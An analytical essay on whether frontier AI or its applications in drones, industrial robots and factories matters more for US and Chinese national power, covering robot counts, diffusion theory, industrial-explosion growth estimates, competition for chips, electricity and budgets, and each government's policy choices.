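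### Whether drones have decided a war

Ukraine's clearest success with drones was at sea. Scharre says Ukraine basically neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet by spending a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive boats, which sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. This changed the course of the naval war but didn't end the war on land, and Scharre doesn't credit the success to AI.

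On land, drones seem to have made the front more static. Firsov thinks their numbers favour Ukraine because they help it watch the front and hold back Russian advances. But they also make it difficult for Ukraine to gather forces and retake territory.

Faster targeting didn't decide the war with Iran either. Steckler thinks the bombing failed strategically despite its huge scale, and he compares it with the American air campaign in Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

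So far, drones have mainly made attacking harder. This is valuable to a defender, whose main aim is to make the invasion fail. Ukraine might have lost much more territory without drones, but it also had artillery, Western missiles and allied intelligence, and nobody can reliably separate their effects. Sullivan's case for using cheap drones to deter a war over Taiwan depends only on this defensive effect. But the Taiwan Strait is much wider than the range of an ordinary FPV drone, so Taiwan's defenders would need larger, more expensive drones to attack far from shore.

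### How long a drone advantage lasts

A particular drone design gives a shorter advantage than a frontier model. The American lead in models is about six to nine months, whereas an enemy may counter a new drone or jammer within weeks. An army can also capture a drone and take it apart, as the Americans did with the Shahed.

The ability to build drones in large numbers and use them well lasts longer than the advantage from any one drone design. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and has over thirty training centres. A rival that obtained a Ukrainian drone would still need the pilots, the cheap parts and the engineers who update the software near the front. Scharre says that finding the best way to use a technology usually matters more than having it first.

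The US Army's experience shows that even this kind of advantage can disappear. In 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq, and the aviation brigade's commander said the mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%. Ten years later an American general dismissed calls for more investment, saying that the Army already had more uncrewed systems than anyone else. Ten years after that, a Ukrainian company beat the American firms in a Pentagon competition. The Army's lead had lasted far longer than any recent lead in frontier models, but the Army lost it by treating drones as accessories for its helicopters.

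A lead in AI models could widen by itself if AI research became self-sustaining, but drones have no feedback loop as powerful. The closest is combat experience, since engineers learn from every flight what to fix and get data for training the next model. Other countries can't get that data by copying a drone. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

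## What industrial robots and factories add, with and without an intelligence explosion

Civilian factories may give AI developers the kind of feedback that combat gives drone makers. A factory that runs AI records what went wrong, and engineers can use those records to train the next model. Some analysts therefore think China's factories will give it an advantage in AI that better American models can't offset. Even if they are wrong, factories make the ships, batteries, drones and shells that a country's power depends on as long as there is no intelligence explosion.

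### How many robots each country has

Counts of industrial robots usually come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. China Daily (2025) reports its 2024 count for China, about five times the American count. For 2025, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives new installations for each country, but the total number of robots in operation only for the world. We can estimate the Chinese and American totals at the end of 2025 if we assume that robots in both countries wear out at the world rate, roughly 4% to 6% a year.

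| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 |
| Installed during 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |
| In operation, end of 2025 (estimate) | 2.3 million | 415,000 | 5.5 |

China's lead is growing, and much of it is recent. Its stock passed 1 million in 2021 and doubled in the next three years, according to GMT8 Press' *China has the largest stock of industrial robots in the world* (2025). On the estimate above, it grew by about 13% in 2025, a rate that would double it every five to six years. The Robot Report ranks the United States eighth in the world in robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, ahead of China (166) and far behind South Korea (1,220). Density gives some indication of how productive each worker is, but the total is a better guide to how much a country can make.

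Chinese factories installed 96,400 robots in 2025 for electronics, 78,900 for car making, and 78,700 for metal and machinery, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Metal and machinery installations rose by 44% in a year and probably matter most for national power, because weapons factories and robot factories both need machined metal parts. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of all the robots, down from 57%, because their sales grew more slowly than foreign suppliers' sales.

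Nearly all of these are programmed robots. An engineer specifies each movement, and the arm repeats it until someone changes the program. China's lead in robots is therefore, for now, a lead in programmed machines. IFR's totals don't separate out robots that use learned models, but humanoid production suggests there are few of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing.

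### Ding's theory of diffusion

Such machines may still determine which country rises. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. The older view is that a country rises by dominating one or two new industries early and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding tests both views against three industrial revolutions.

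In explaining Britain's rise, Ding puts more weight on cheaper iron and the machinery it made possible across many trades than on cotton mills, the usual explanation. Britain had far more mechanics than France who could install and repair machines and adapt them to different workshops, though it was not clearly ahead in science.

Germany dominated the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the foremost economic power, so dominance in a leading industry did not decide the outcome. Ding credits American machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and guns, and the country's many mechanical engineers who knew how to use them.

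Japan is his third case. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. American companies used computers in more industries than Japanese companies did, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

In each case, the country that rose had a broad base of competent engineers, which mattered more than having the best inventors. Industrial robots resemble the machine tools of the second case because the same robot arm can help make cars, phones or missiles. If Ding is right, installing 354,000 robots in a year matters more for a country than publishing the best AI model.

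Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China. In separate work he argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them. Some figures on AI use support him. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3% of people in the United States and 16.3% in China were using AI in the second half of 2025, although Microsoft's data on China were less complete. China seems to be very good at spreading technology inside factories but less good at it elsewhere.

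Three cases are few, and each has other explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports had relied unusually heavily on the country's minerals, an advantage Germany could not have matched by training more engineers. America also had an enormous home market.

A more serious problem for this comparison is that diffusion theory assumes followers can obtain the technology. American firms could buy European machines, hire European chemists and read European journals. If a country kept its best AI to itself while that AI improved rapidly, other countries would have much less to adopt. AI might also relieve the shortage of engineers that limits diffusion in Ding's theory, since a country with enough chips could run as many copies as it wanted of a model that could do an ordinary engineer's job.

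### The two loops

Luong wrote *Two Loops* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two feedback loops that are supposed to strengthen each other, one in software and one in factories.

In the software loop, Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, developers adapt the models, and the laboratories learn from the adaptations and from each other's work. There is good evidence for this. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of the most downloaded models late that year was a small video-captioning program that ByteDance built on a Qwen model.

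The factory loop starts when a manufacturer uses one of these cheap models. Its cameras and machines produce data, the data improve the model, and the better model makes it worthwhile to use AI for more of the work. Small models connect the two loops. A factory needs only a modest vision model to spot scratches on a phone case, trained on pictures from its own production line and running on a computer beside it. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who think small models can handle most of the routine steps that AI agents perform, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models.

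If the factory loop works as described, American controls on advanced chips barely affect it. China's government also encourages the loop by classing data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Since 2023, its accounting rules have let companies put data on their balance sheets. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the current five-year plan directs AI research toward physical uses.

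### Whether anyone has measured the factory loop

Luong's best example is a factory in Guangdong, where data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This is evidence for only part of the loop. The rest would require evidence that the data also made the model better in other factories, and that those factories then used more AI.

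Luong offers no such measurement, and notes that governments have no standard way to track how much companies use AI. Researchers could help by running a fairly simple experiment in which they train two copies of a model, one with the Guangdong data and one without, and compare them in a plant that neither was trained on.

Such a loop is possible in theory. The economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe can run through data as well as chips, since higher output also produces more training data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that data can drive a simplified economy, in which all sectors are alike, to full automation in finite time if people keep saving enough. Neither result measures how much a year of data from a Chinese factory improves a model, which is what matters here.

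Data from industrial robots is probably less useful for training other robots than the size of the robot stock suggests. A programmed arm that makes the same weld a million times produces a million nearly identical records. These are good for detecting a bad weld but would do little to help a robot learn to pick up an object it has never seen. Developers teach robots dexterity with recordings of people operating machines by remote control, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). A country could get more of that data by hiring thousands of operators and giving them varied tasks than by installing another million welding arms.

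Chinese companies also don't pool their data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. Letting companies count data as an asset may make this worse by giving them another reason not to share it.

When Chinese firms do share models and data, foreigners benefit too. A factory in Ohio can download Qwen as easily as one in Guangdong. American robotics companies can presumably study the training datasets published by the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier.

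China would still gain a lot from a factory loop that stayed local. Its plants would waste less, break down less often and switch more quickly to new products. Because China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, it would gain more from each of these improvements than any other country. On present evidence, this steady industrial advantage seems much more likely than an AI lead that grows by itself.

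### What learned robots can do, and whether they lead to general AI

Robots that learn have improved a lot. Binder reports that robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Shanghai AI Lab built a robot controller on one of Alibaba's small open models, so the software loop has already reached robotics.

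Denain and Rivière say most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Folding laundry in a demonstration is easier than working a shift. If a robot assembles 1,000 boxes a day and fails on 1% of them, a person has to step in ten times a day, and on a fast production line each interruption can stop everything behind it. Factories still use programmed robots partly because they are so predictable.

Luong reports that many Chinese researchers consider embodied AI a likely route to AGI. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo argues that language models must interact with the physical world to develop a model of how it works. Researchers at Tsinghua University describe a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps, a robot carries them out, and the results correct the model's understanding. If embodied AI is the best route to AGI, the distinction between frontier AI and its applications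 mostly disappears, because the country with the most robots in varied use would also be collecting the best data for training a frontier model.

Binder thinks instead that general AI will improve robots, because an AI that could do every job people do remotely would already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and could therefore operate a robot. The evidence so far supports Binder. Methods that worked for language and images have made robots much better, and there is no well-known case of robot data making a general model much better. But few people have tried training a general model on a very large and varied collection of robot data, so Poo's idea remains open.

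Physical skill could also arrive much later than office skill. Machines struggle with some things people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In a numerical example, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has AI take over a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92. These dates shouldn't be taken seriously, because the example assumes that the world's AI hardware could perform only 10²² operations a year in 2025. By Luong's figures, training xAI's Grok 4 alone took about 50,000 times that many. The example also assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computation as the cognitive one, and that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the delay between the two tasks would shrink from 80 years to 23. Even a 23-year delay would make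 existing factory workers very valuable to a country with a superintelligent AI.

### How fast robots could build robots

Today it makes little sense to build many more factories than we can staff. Binder notes that the American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of its investment on replacing what wears out. If a factory could make its own robot workers, its owners could put most of the output into building more factories, and an industrial explosion could begin.

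Binder estimates how quickly the whole system of industries could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. The estimate combines data on each industry's equipment with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Suppose $100 worth of machines, buildings and robots can produce another $56 worth in a year, after paying for materials and wear. If the new equipment also goes straight to work, the total doubles in about 15 months (ln 2 / 0.56 = 1.24 years).

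*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a central estimate of 0.56 per year for the growth rate, assuming that factories keep their current hours and methods. If they ran nearly around the clock, the rate would be 0.79 and the doubling time between 10 and 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the economy would still double in a little over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* considers production that isn't designed around human workers, which would make growth faster still.

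Other estimates start from what a robot earns. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the more cautious assumption that a robot returns 200% a year, paying for itself in under six months, and concludes that the number of robots might double in months. But these payback times depend on today's wages. After the first few million robots, an hour of robot work would be worth much less than $30, and the profits can buy more robots only as fast as factories can make them.

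| Source | What doubles | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| IFR's forecast to 2029 | Robots installed per year worldwide | About 9 years |
| Denain and Rivière | Production of established robot types after a surge in demand | 10 to 16 months |
| Binder, Part 1 | A fully automated economy that is already built for growth | 10 to 15 months |
| Binder, Part 2 | Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | 2.4 to 4.3 years |
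| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Robots paid for out of their own earnings | Months |

The two Binder estimates differ because today's economy is badly arranged for this purpose. It produces many haircuts, restaurant meals and houses but relatively few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* works out the fastest way to shift production towards goods like machine tools while people go on consuming as much as they do now. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. Electricity, the slowest of the important sectors, takes about two and a half years to double if everything runs around the clock, and about four if we allow for construction time. The next doubling is much quicker.

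### Energy, materials and machine tools

The United States already owns about $50 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, but Part 2 finds that converting some of them would save a few months at most. People are using most of these assets, and shopping centres and suburban houses aren't much use for making turbines.

Denain and Rivière examine what it takes to make robots when ordinary engineers and workers run production and robots can't yet help. The tightest limit on humanoids is the supply of precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. That is 30 times current humanoid production but still far too few to replace much of the workforce.

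Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. In their scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, and three years later the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. Making 10 million a year would take the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

Their historical cases show that money and urgency don't remove these delays. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with government funding. Annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, partly because car factories were converted. Conversion may also be the best option for the United States now. A new plant in a Western country usually takes at least two years to build, but Ford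 converted an existing plant in Louisville in 8 to 10 months. China can build a new plant in 6 to 9 months when everything goes well.

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so the economy could absorb much higher costs for most raw materials. Part 1 assumes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as companies move to poorer deposits, and finds that this would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times today's size with today's methods would use up most of the recoverable reserves. Binder expects a switch to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

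Chips are more disputed. In the discussion under Part 1, one reader argued that the chip industry is so complicated and has such long lead times that it might be impossible to double it every year, however much money was spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck might not show up in averages for a larger sector. The reader has a good point, because a shortage of an input that accounts for 1% of a product's cost can hold up the whole product, as happened to carmakers when they ran short of cheap chips in 2021.

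In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a version of this argument about the whole economy. They argue that output depends on "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, so automating everything else accelerates growth much less than simple models predict. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone whose job had been automated could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This works if the remaining task is something like tightening bolts, but not if it is repairing the machines that make chips, which very few people know how to do, or if the weak link is a permit or an electrical transformer instead of a worker.

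In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about these estimates. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the estimates show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the transition estimates assume a planner who always makes the best investment, in a country where AI can already do every job. In practice, investors would build some of the wrong factories, and residents would object to new power lines.

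### Whether existing factories would become decisive or obsolete

People who accept that an industrial explosion is possible disagree about how much today's factories would matter in one. Some think they would be decisive, because superintelligent software needs machines to act in the physical world and China has most of them. Others think they would become obsolete, because a leader whose factories double every year would soon have more than anyone started with.

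A fivefold lead is smaller than it sounds when things are doubling. China's lead of 5.15 to 1 in 2024 equals about 2.4 doublings (log₂ 5.15 = 2.36). If the United States doubles its robots every *u* years and China every *c* years, the United States catches up after

2.36 / (1/*u* − 1/*c*) years.

| The United States doubles | China doubles | Years until the United States catches up |
|---|---|---|
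| Every year | Never | 2.4 |
| Every year | Every six years, roughly its pace in 2025 | 2.8 |
| Every year | Every two years | 4.7 |
| Every year | Every year | Never |

The first two rows support the view that factories become obsolete, but only if China goes without comparable AI the whole time. China would then lose in under three years an advantage it took decades to build. But the American lead at the end of 2026 is six to nine months.

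If the United States starts doubling its robot stock every year and China follows nine months later, the American stock will have grown by a factor of 1.7 when China starts, cutting China's lead from about fivefold to threefold. Both countries then grow at the same rate, so the lead stays at about threefold. For a nine-month head start to erase the lead, the American stock would have to double every 3.8 months. With yearly doubling, even the two-year head start that Binder uses as an example would multiply the American stock only by four, leaving the United States slightly behind.

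The calculation favours the United States by assuming it can start immediately. If a new American plant takes two years to build, a rival nine months behind would have the same AI well before the plant opened. China could then build its own plant in less than half the time. Binder couldn't find reliable input-output data for China but expects its economy to grow somewhat faster than the American one under full automation, because it relies more on labour.

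Existing factories keep much of their value if the lead in AI is short, but lose it if the lead lasts several years or the trailing country never accelerates. Whether an AI lead lasts therefore matters nearly as much for the value of robots as for the value of frontier models.

Counting robots may exaggerate China's position in one respect. In Part 2's faster scenario, the United States has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. China's present 2.3 million would add little to that, and many of them are fixed arms without cameras in car plants. Better software could make some of them far more useful, since industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones. But the companies that make the arms, and their suppliers of reducers, motors and bearings, matter more than the existing arms. Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese reducer makers,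 robot assemblers and their customers are in the same industrial clusters, which lets them improve their products much faster than their more scattered Japanese competitors.

In another respect, robot numbers understate China's position. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and electricity supply takes the longest to expand. By Part 2's estimates, the first doubling of US generation would take around four years even at the fastest possible pace. China's twofold lead in electricity would therefore last longer than its fivefold lead in robots.

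Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides an industrial explosion into phases, the first of which is human labour directed by AI. This phase might suit China best, because a country with a large manufacturing workforce could raise output just by giving its workers better instructions. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such a government could overrule local objections to power lines, but it could also order the wrong factories and learn of the mistake late.

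Mateusz suggests that China might strike first if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States would then have to fight with the factories it already had, because much better ones due to open two years later would come too late.

The United States might not have to catch up alone. Japan had 450,500 robots in 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). Together the two countries had about 844,000, which cuts China's lead to 2.4 to 1, or 1.3 doublings. All the countries other than China had 2.6 million, more than China did. If the American government could count on Japanese reducers, Korean batteries and German machine tools, it would start from a much better position than you would expect from its own robot count.

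## Whether frontier development and applications compete for the same resources

Ranking frontier models above applications changes what a government should do only where the two compete for the same limited supplies. Buying gear units from Japan and batteries from South Korea, for example, wouldn't leave American AI laboratories with fewer chips.

### Money

Private companies pay for most frontier development in the United States, while taxpayers pay for military drones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme and $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems, such as the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget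 Request*, 2026).

| Pentagon request | Amount | The four companies' plans for 2026 are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous systems, 2027 | $74.2 billion | 9 |
| Drone Dominance alone, 2027 | $53.6 billion | 12 |
| Drone Dominance per year, if the Pentagon spreads it over five years | $10.7 billion | 61 |
| Autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 49 |

Tom's Hardware later put the companies' planned capital spending at about $725 billion, which would raise every ratio by about a ninth. But the data centres are used both for frontier development and to run finished models for customers, including armies and factories.

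Pentagon drone funding is rising less suddenly than the headlines suggested. The request for the Pentagon's drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, went from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070% according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), but that office used to control only a small part of the drone budget. The 2026 figure in the table, from Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, is a fairer baseline because it covers the whole department. On that basis, the request grew between five- and sixfold, or somewhat less if the earlier figure leaves out some defences against enemy drones.

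If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, Congress couldn't spend the savings on drones. Data centres aren't leaving factories short of money either. If an industrial robot costs $100,000 including installation (an invented figure), the 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 cost about $4 billion, or 0.6% of the four companies' planned spending. Manufacturers could double their purchases without noticeably reducing the capital available for AI. Brookings raises the worry that data-centre investment could crowd out other economic activity, but doesn't estimate by how much.

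Public money is different, because Congress can move it between drones and computing infrastructure. The drone request is part of a $102.5 billion section of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which also includes $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure, much of it government-owned. The Pentagon proposes to spend the $46 billion on a central facility for training, regional centres next to military commands, and computers in containers for use in the field, rather than on a competitor to Claude or GPT. Much of that hardware would run applications, and a headquarters that uses AI to direct a fleet of drones needs both the computers and the drones.

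Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion (less than a third) would buy drones and other uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to training people. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8%, would go to the software that lets drones work together, where better AI models might help most.

Drones compete for money mainly with older weapons. Nearly all of the drone request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and only $1 billion is in the regular budget. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "not an option" (Smith, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, 2026). By 3 September, Congress hadn't passed the regular defence spending bill either (Congressional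 Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators cut the request for Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that also relies on reconciliation, and warned that this reliance threatened the programme's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if the extra money didn't come, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. That would shift money from weapons such as fighter jets to drones, without affecting the frontier laboratories.

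### Chips and electricity

A drone's processor is far weaker than the chips that train frontier models, so a shortage of data-centre chips wouldn't stop a drone factory. Applications compete with frontier development when they run in data centres, because a chip that is searching satellite images for missile launchers can't help train a new model at the same time. The United States has so many of these chips that military use takes only a small share.

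The conflict is sharper in China. Chan identifies advanced chipmaking capacity as the country's main near-term bottleneck. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they use older ones, which ruin more chips and raise the cost of the rest. According to press reports he cites, they hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year within one or two years. Until then, each wafer used for a laboratory's AI chips probably leaves one fewer for phone or car processors.

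Frontier development and applications both need critical minerals, so increasing the supply for one helps the other. Drone and robot motors use rare-earth magnets, chips use gallium and germanium, and China dominates the refining of all these materials. In October 2025, China announced export rules that would cover any product with as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, according to Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, almost as much as for drones. A new American refinery would be useful whether frontier capability or applications turned out to matter more for national power.

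American data centres and factories compete most directly for electricity. Chan cites a forecast that data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their 2024 consumption and about 9% of American demand. Data centres also need transformers and grid connections, which are in short supply, so a factory in the same region may have to wait for them or pay more. Drone assembly needs much less power than making steel or aluminium, so the competition affects heavy industry more than drone makers.

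Electricity is much less of a constraint in China. The country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. If that capacity produces a fifth of its theoretical maximum on average, it will supply about 950 terawatt-hours a year, twice what all data centres in the United States are expected to use in 2030. If the Chinese government wanted both data centres and factories, it would run short of chips long before it ran short of power.

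If a technology company pays for new power lines and generators, nearby factories that compete with it for electricity may also be able to use them later, especially if AI companies build fewer data centres than they now plan. In the meantime, the factories may have to pay higher bills.

### Engineers, procurement and political attention

Frontier laboratories and the companies that apply AI in drones and factories mostly hire different people. The laboratories compete for a few thousand researchers who know how to train very large models, while drone makers and factories mostly need people who can design motors, write software for small processors and keep production lines running.

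The overlap is mostly among people who train the models that control robots. Google DeepMind builds both general models and some of the best robotics models, so a researcher it assigns to robots isn't working on the next Gemini. Budgets don't show how common such choices are, but they probably involve far fewer people than the shortage of technicians does. China has an advantage in technicians. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who lists "mid-level talent" among the strengths that suit China's strategy of spreading AI widely.

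Laboratories can train models without a military contract, so procurement is a shared constraint only when the armed forces want to use a model. New models and new drones must then both wait for officials to test and approve them. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that approval for secret American military networks can take more than 12 months. He also cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude to prepare the operations against Iran. If so, the delay was at least twice the American lead over China. More testers would therefore make both frontier models and drones more useful to the military.

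Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier drone programme, had no permanent office or steady funding, and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025, according to Defense One (2026). Frontier development and the laboratories played no part in this. A stable budget for Replicator would have done more to speed up American drone production than questioning the size of data centres.

Congress has time for only a few large bills, so political attention is limited, but fear of China draws attention to both frontier AI and drones. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence officials and contractors were warning about Chinese ambitions.

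A rich country can put frontier AI first and still buy nearly all the drones and robots it can use. China and middle powers have fewer advanced chips, so they face a more severe trade-off between the two.

### What the United States has chosen

American policy has moved between the two views. Under President Biden, some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and this belief partly motivated the restrictions on chip sales to China. Officials under President Trump disagree among themselves. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a goal of diffusion.

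The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines both approaches. It begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, then seeks that dominance largely through wide use of American products. The plan favours removing regulations, approving data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, particularly the military. Faster approval for data centres helps both laboratories pursuing superintelligence and businesses that use AI, such as a bank that wants a cheaper chatbot.

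The Pentagon is also spending on both. Besides drones and computing, it wants $500 million for projects that use AI to write intelligence reports, support cyber operations, speed up manufacturing and maintain equipment. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret.

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It neither pays for faster progress nor requires anyone to slow down, so it is little evidence of how the government ranks frontier AI against drones. Its name does suggest that superintelligence has become a respectable subject at the White House.

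### What China has chosen

China's State Council, its cabinet, launched the AI Plus Initiative in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and China's economy and society should run on AI by 2035. Froman attributes similar targets of 70%, 90% and 100% of "key sectors" to the 14th Five-Year Plan, but that plan ended in 2025 and he seems to mean the AI Plus figures. The difference between users and sectors matters because people can start using an AI agent on their phones much faster than a steelworks can reorganise its production.

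Froman also cites an official estimate that more than 60% of large Chinese manufacturers would be using AI in some form by the end of 2025. "Some form" could mean a single camera that checks for scratches, so the estimate doesn't show how much production has changed.

China's current five-year plan, from March 2026, makes embodied AI a priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign restrictions, above all in semiconductors. Embodied AI is also one of the main targets of a new $138 billion national venture fund. Chan compares the effort to build a domestic chip industry to the Manhattan Project, though he doesn't think Chinese policymakers are aiming for AGI.

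In its 2019 defence white paper, China said it expected warfare to become increasingly "intelligent", and Chan says its armed forces and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence. The swarms and captured-image datasets already mentioned fit that aim. China doesn't publish a defence budget detailed enough to compare with the Pentagon's $53.6 billion, so outsiders can't say with confidence which country spends more on military drones, or how China divides its money between drones and military computing.

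### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's official texts suggest that it isn't racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI Plus Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than a machine smarter than any human. These texts are limited evidence, however, because a government that wanted to surprise its rivals wouldn't announce the attempt in an economic plan.

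Spending is harder to hide. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into a single project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. It could do so later, and Graylin accepts that Beijing can direct its companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

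Some Chinese companies are racing toward AGI, though their ambitions don't amount to a national programme. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, both talk about reaching AGI, and their companies build some of China's best models.

China's emphasis on applications might simply result from its shortage of chips. A country that can't win on computing power has good reason to say that something else matters more. If so, China would start racing to develop frontier AI as soon as it had enough chips.

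Chinese leaders apparently favoured AI applications even before the chip shortage gave them another reason to. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the AI Plus initiative closely matches how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. AI Plus also resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through industry.

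When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers. In a spring 2026 essay, Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that China had not yet bought any. A government that expected the AI race to end in two years would probably have taken every chip it could get, but one that expected it to last fifteen might refuse them, because dependence on Nvidia would leave it exposed to the next change in American policy.

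China's government is therefore probably not racing for superintelligence now, but it is building an industry that would let it start later. Directing most of the country's new AI chips to one or two laboratories would be much stronger evidence of a race than any change of wording in a government plan.

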